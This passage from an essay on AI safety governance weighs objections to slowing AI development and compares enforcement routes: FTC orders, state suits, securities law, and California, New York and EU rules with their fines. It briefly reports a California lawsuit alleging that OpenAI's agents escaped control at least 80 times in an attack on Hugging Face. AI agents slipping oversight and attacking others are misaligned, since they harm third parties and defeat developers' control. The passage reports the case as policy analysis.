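Evaluators have at least shown they will publish criticism. In an updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR examined the section on automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Customers, courts and legislators can use a finding like that, but the voluntary arrangements don't oblige a company to stop when an evaluator disagrees with it.

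### Objections to slowing down

Trump wants AI companies to regulate themselves and keep building. He has praised their "tremendous self-policing", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." There is a serious economic argument for his position, since AI investment is supporting American growth. But the decision rule predicts that a company policing itself will mostly prevent the harms it would have to pay for.

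Zuckerberg signed the accord and called it a starting point for standards across the industry, though he had suggested earlier in September that the industry didn't need to slow down. The two positions are compatible because an auditor costs Meta far less than a delay would. A slowdown could let Meta catch up if every company had to stop at the level of today's best model, but Meta would stay behind if everyone slowed down equally.

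Another common objection is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American leaders. They train on American models' answers, copy proven techniques and sometimes benefit from leaks. According to the article, if American companies held each new model back for six months, the delay should preserve most of the real gap, because their Chinese rivals would have to wait longer to learn from it.

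That is a good answer to the objection for release delays. But according to ChinaTalk, limits on computing power or automated research would cost the United States some of its lead, though probably not all of it. The estimates are also uncertain, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved without American models to follow. If much of what they learn comes from spies inside American companies, delaying public releases would slow them less.

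Some critics suspect that leading developers want rules to keep smaller competitors out. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha rejects this suspicion about Amodei on the grounds that Amodei treats opposing arguments fairly. But a sincere person can still propose a rule that helps his company. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.03 percent of revenue at a company with $68 billion in annual sales, but 20 percent at a start-up with $100 million.

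Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. Amodei's proposals would also burden Anthropic. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect developers from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to shut out rivals would be more likely to ask for a single weak law and protection from lawsuits.

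### How the law can enforce a promise

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, including about safety. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The commission has opened an investigation of the AI industry, and a developer that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would be taking an obvious risk.

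States have similar powers. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that the company's safety promises were deceptive and that its conduct was a public nuisance. His office says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but lost control of its agents at least 80 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

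According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on his claims yet. If he wins, general assurances about testing could become expensive for every developer that gives them.

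Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Those who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If the falsehood came to light and the shares fell to $10 below the offering price as a result, buyers could claim up to $9.8 billion. But the statement must have been false when Anthropic made it, so a sincere promise that the company later abandoned doesn't qualify. A vague assurance usually doesn't either.

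California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to publish a framework applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which spares start-ups most of the cost.

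Under SB 53, a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. A company can also write a less demanding document to comply with the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi considers this evidence that developers will give regulators one document and use another "for real". An honest company might also keep two documents, to avoid the risk of a fine for missing an ambitious internal goal.

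New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, which California's law does not. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, did not pass.

The main laws differ greatly in the size of their penalties:

| Law | What it enforces | Maximum fine | In force |
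|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer's own framework, incident reports and truthful statements about risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A published framework and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Risk assessment, security, documentation and incident reports | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

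In the invented example, a company gained $870 million by releasing early while its rival waited. If regulators catch half of all breaches, a $1 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $500,000 to the company. California's fine is therefore far too small to make a company delay a valuable model, though a proven violation would also bring bad press and help anyone suing for damages.

The European fine is much larger, but it depends on the previous year's revenue, which may be a small fraction of current revenue for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. After a full year at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion, the limit would be about $2 billion. With an even chance of getting caught, that would be just enough to outweigh a gain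 of $870 million. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, which could cost a developer with many European customers more than the fine.
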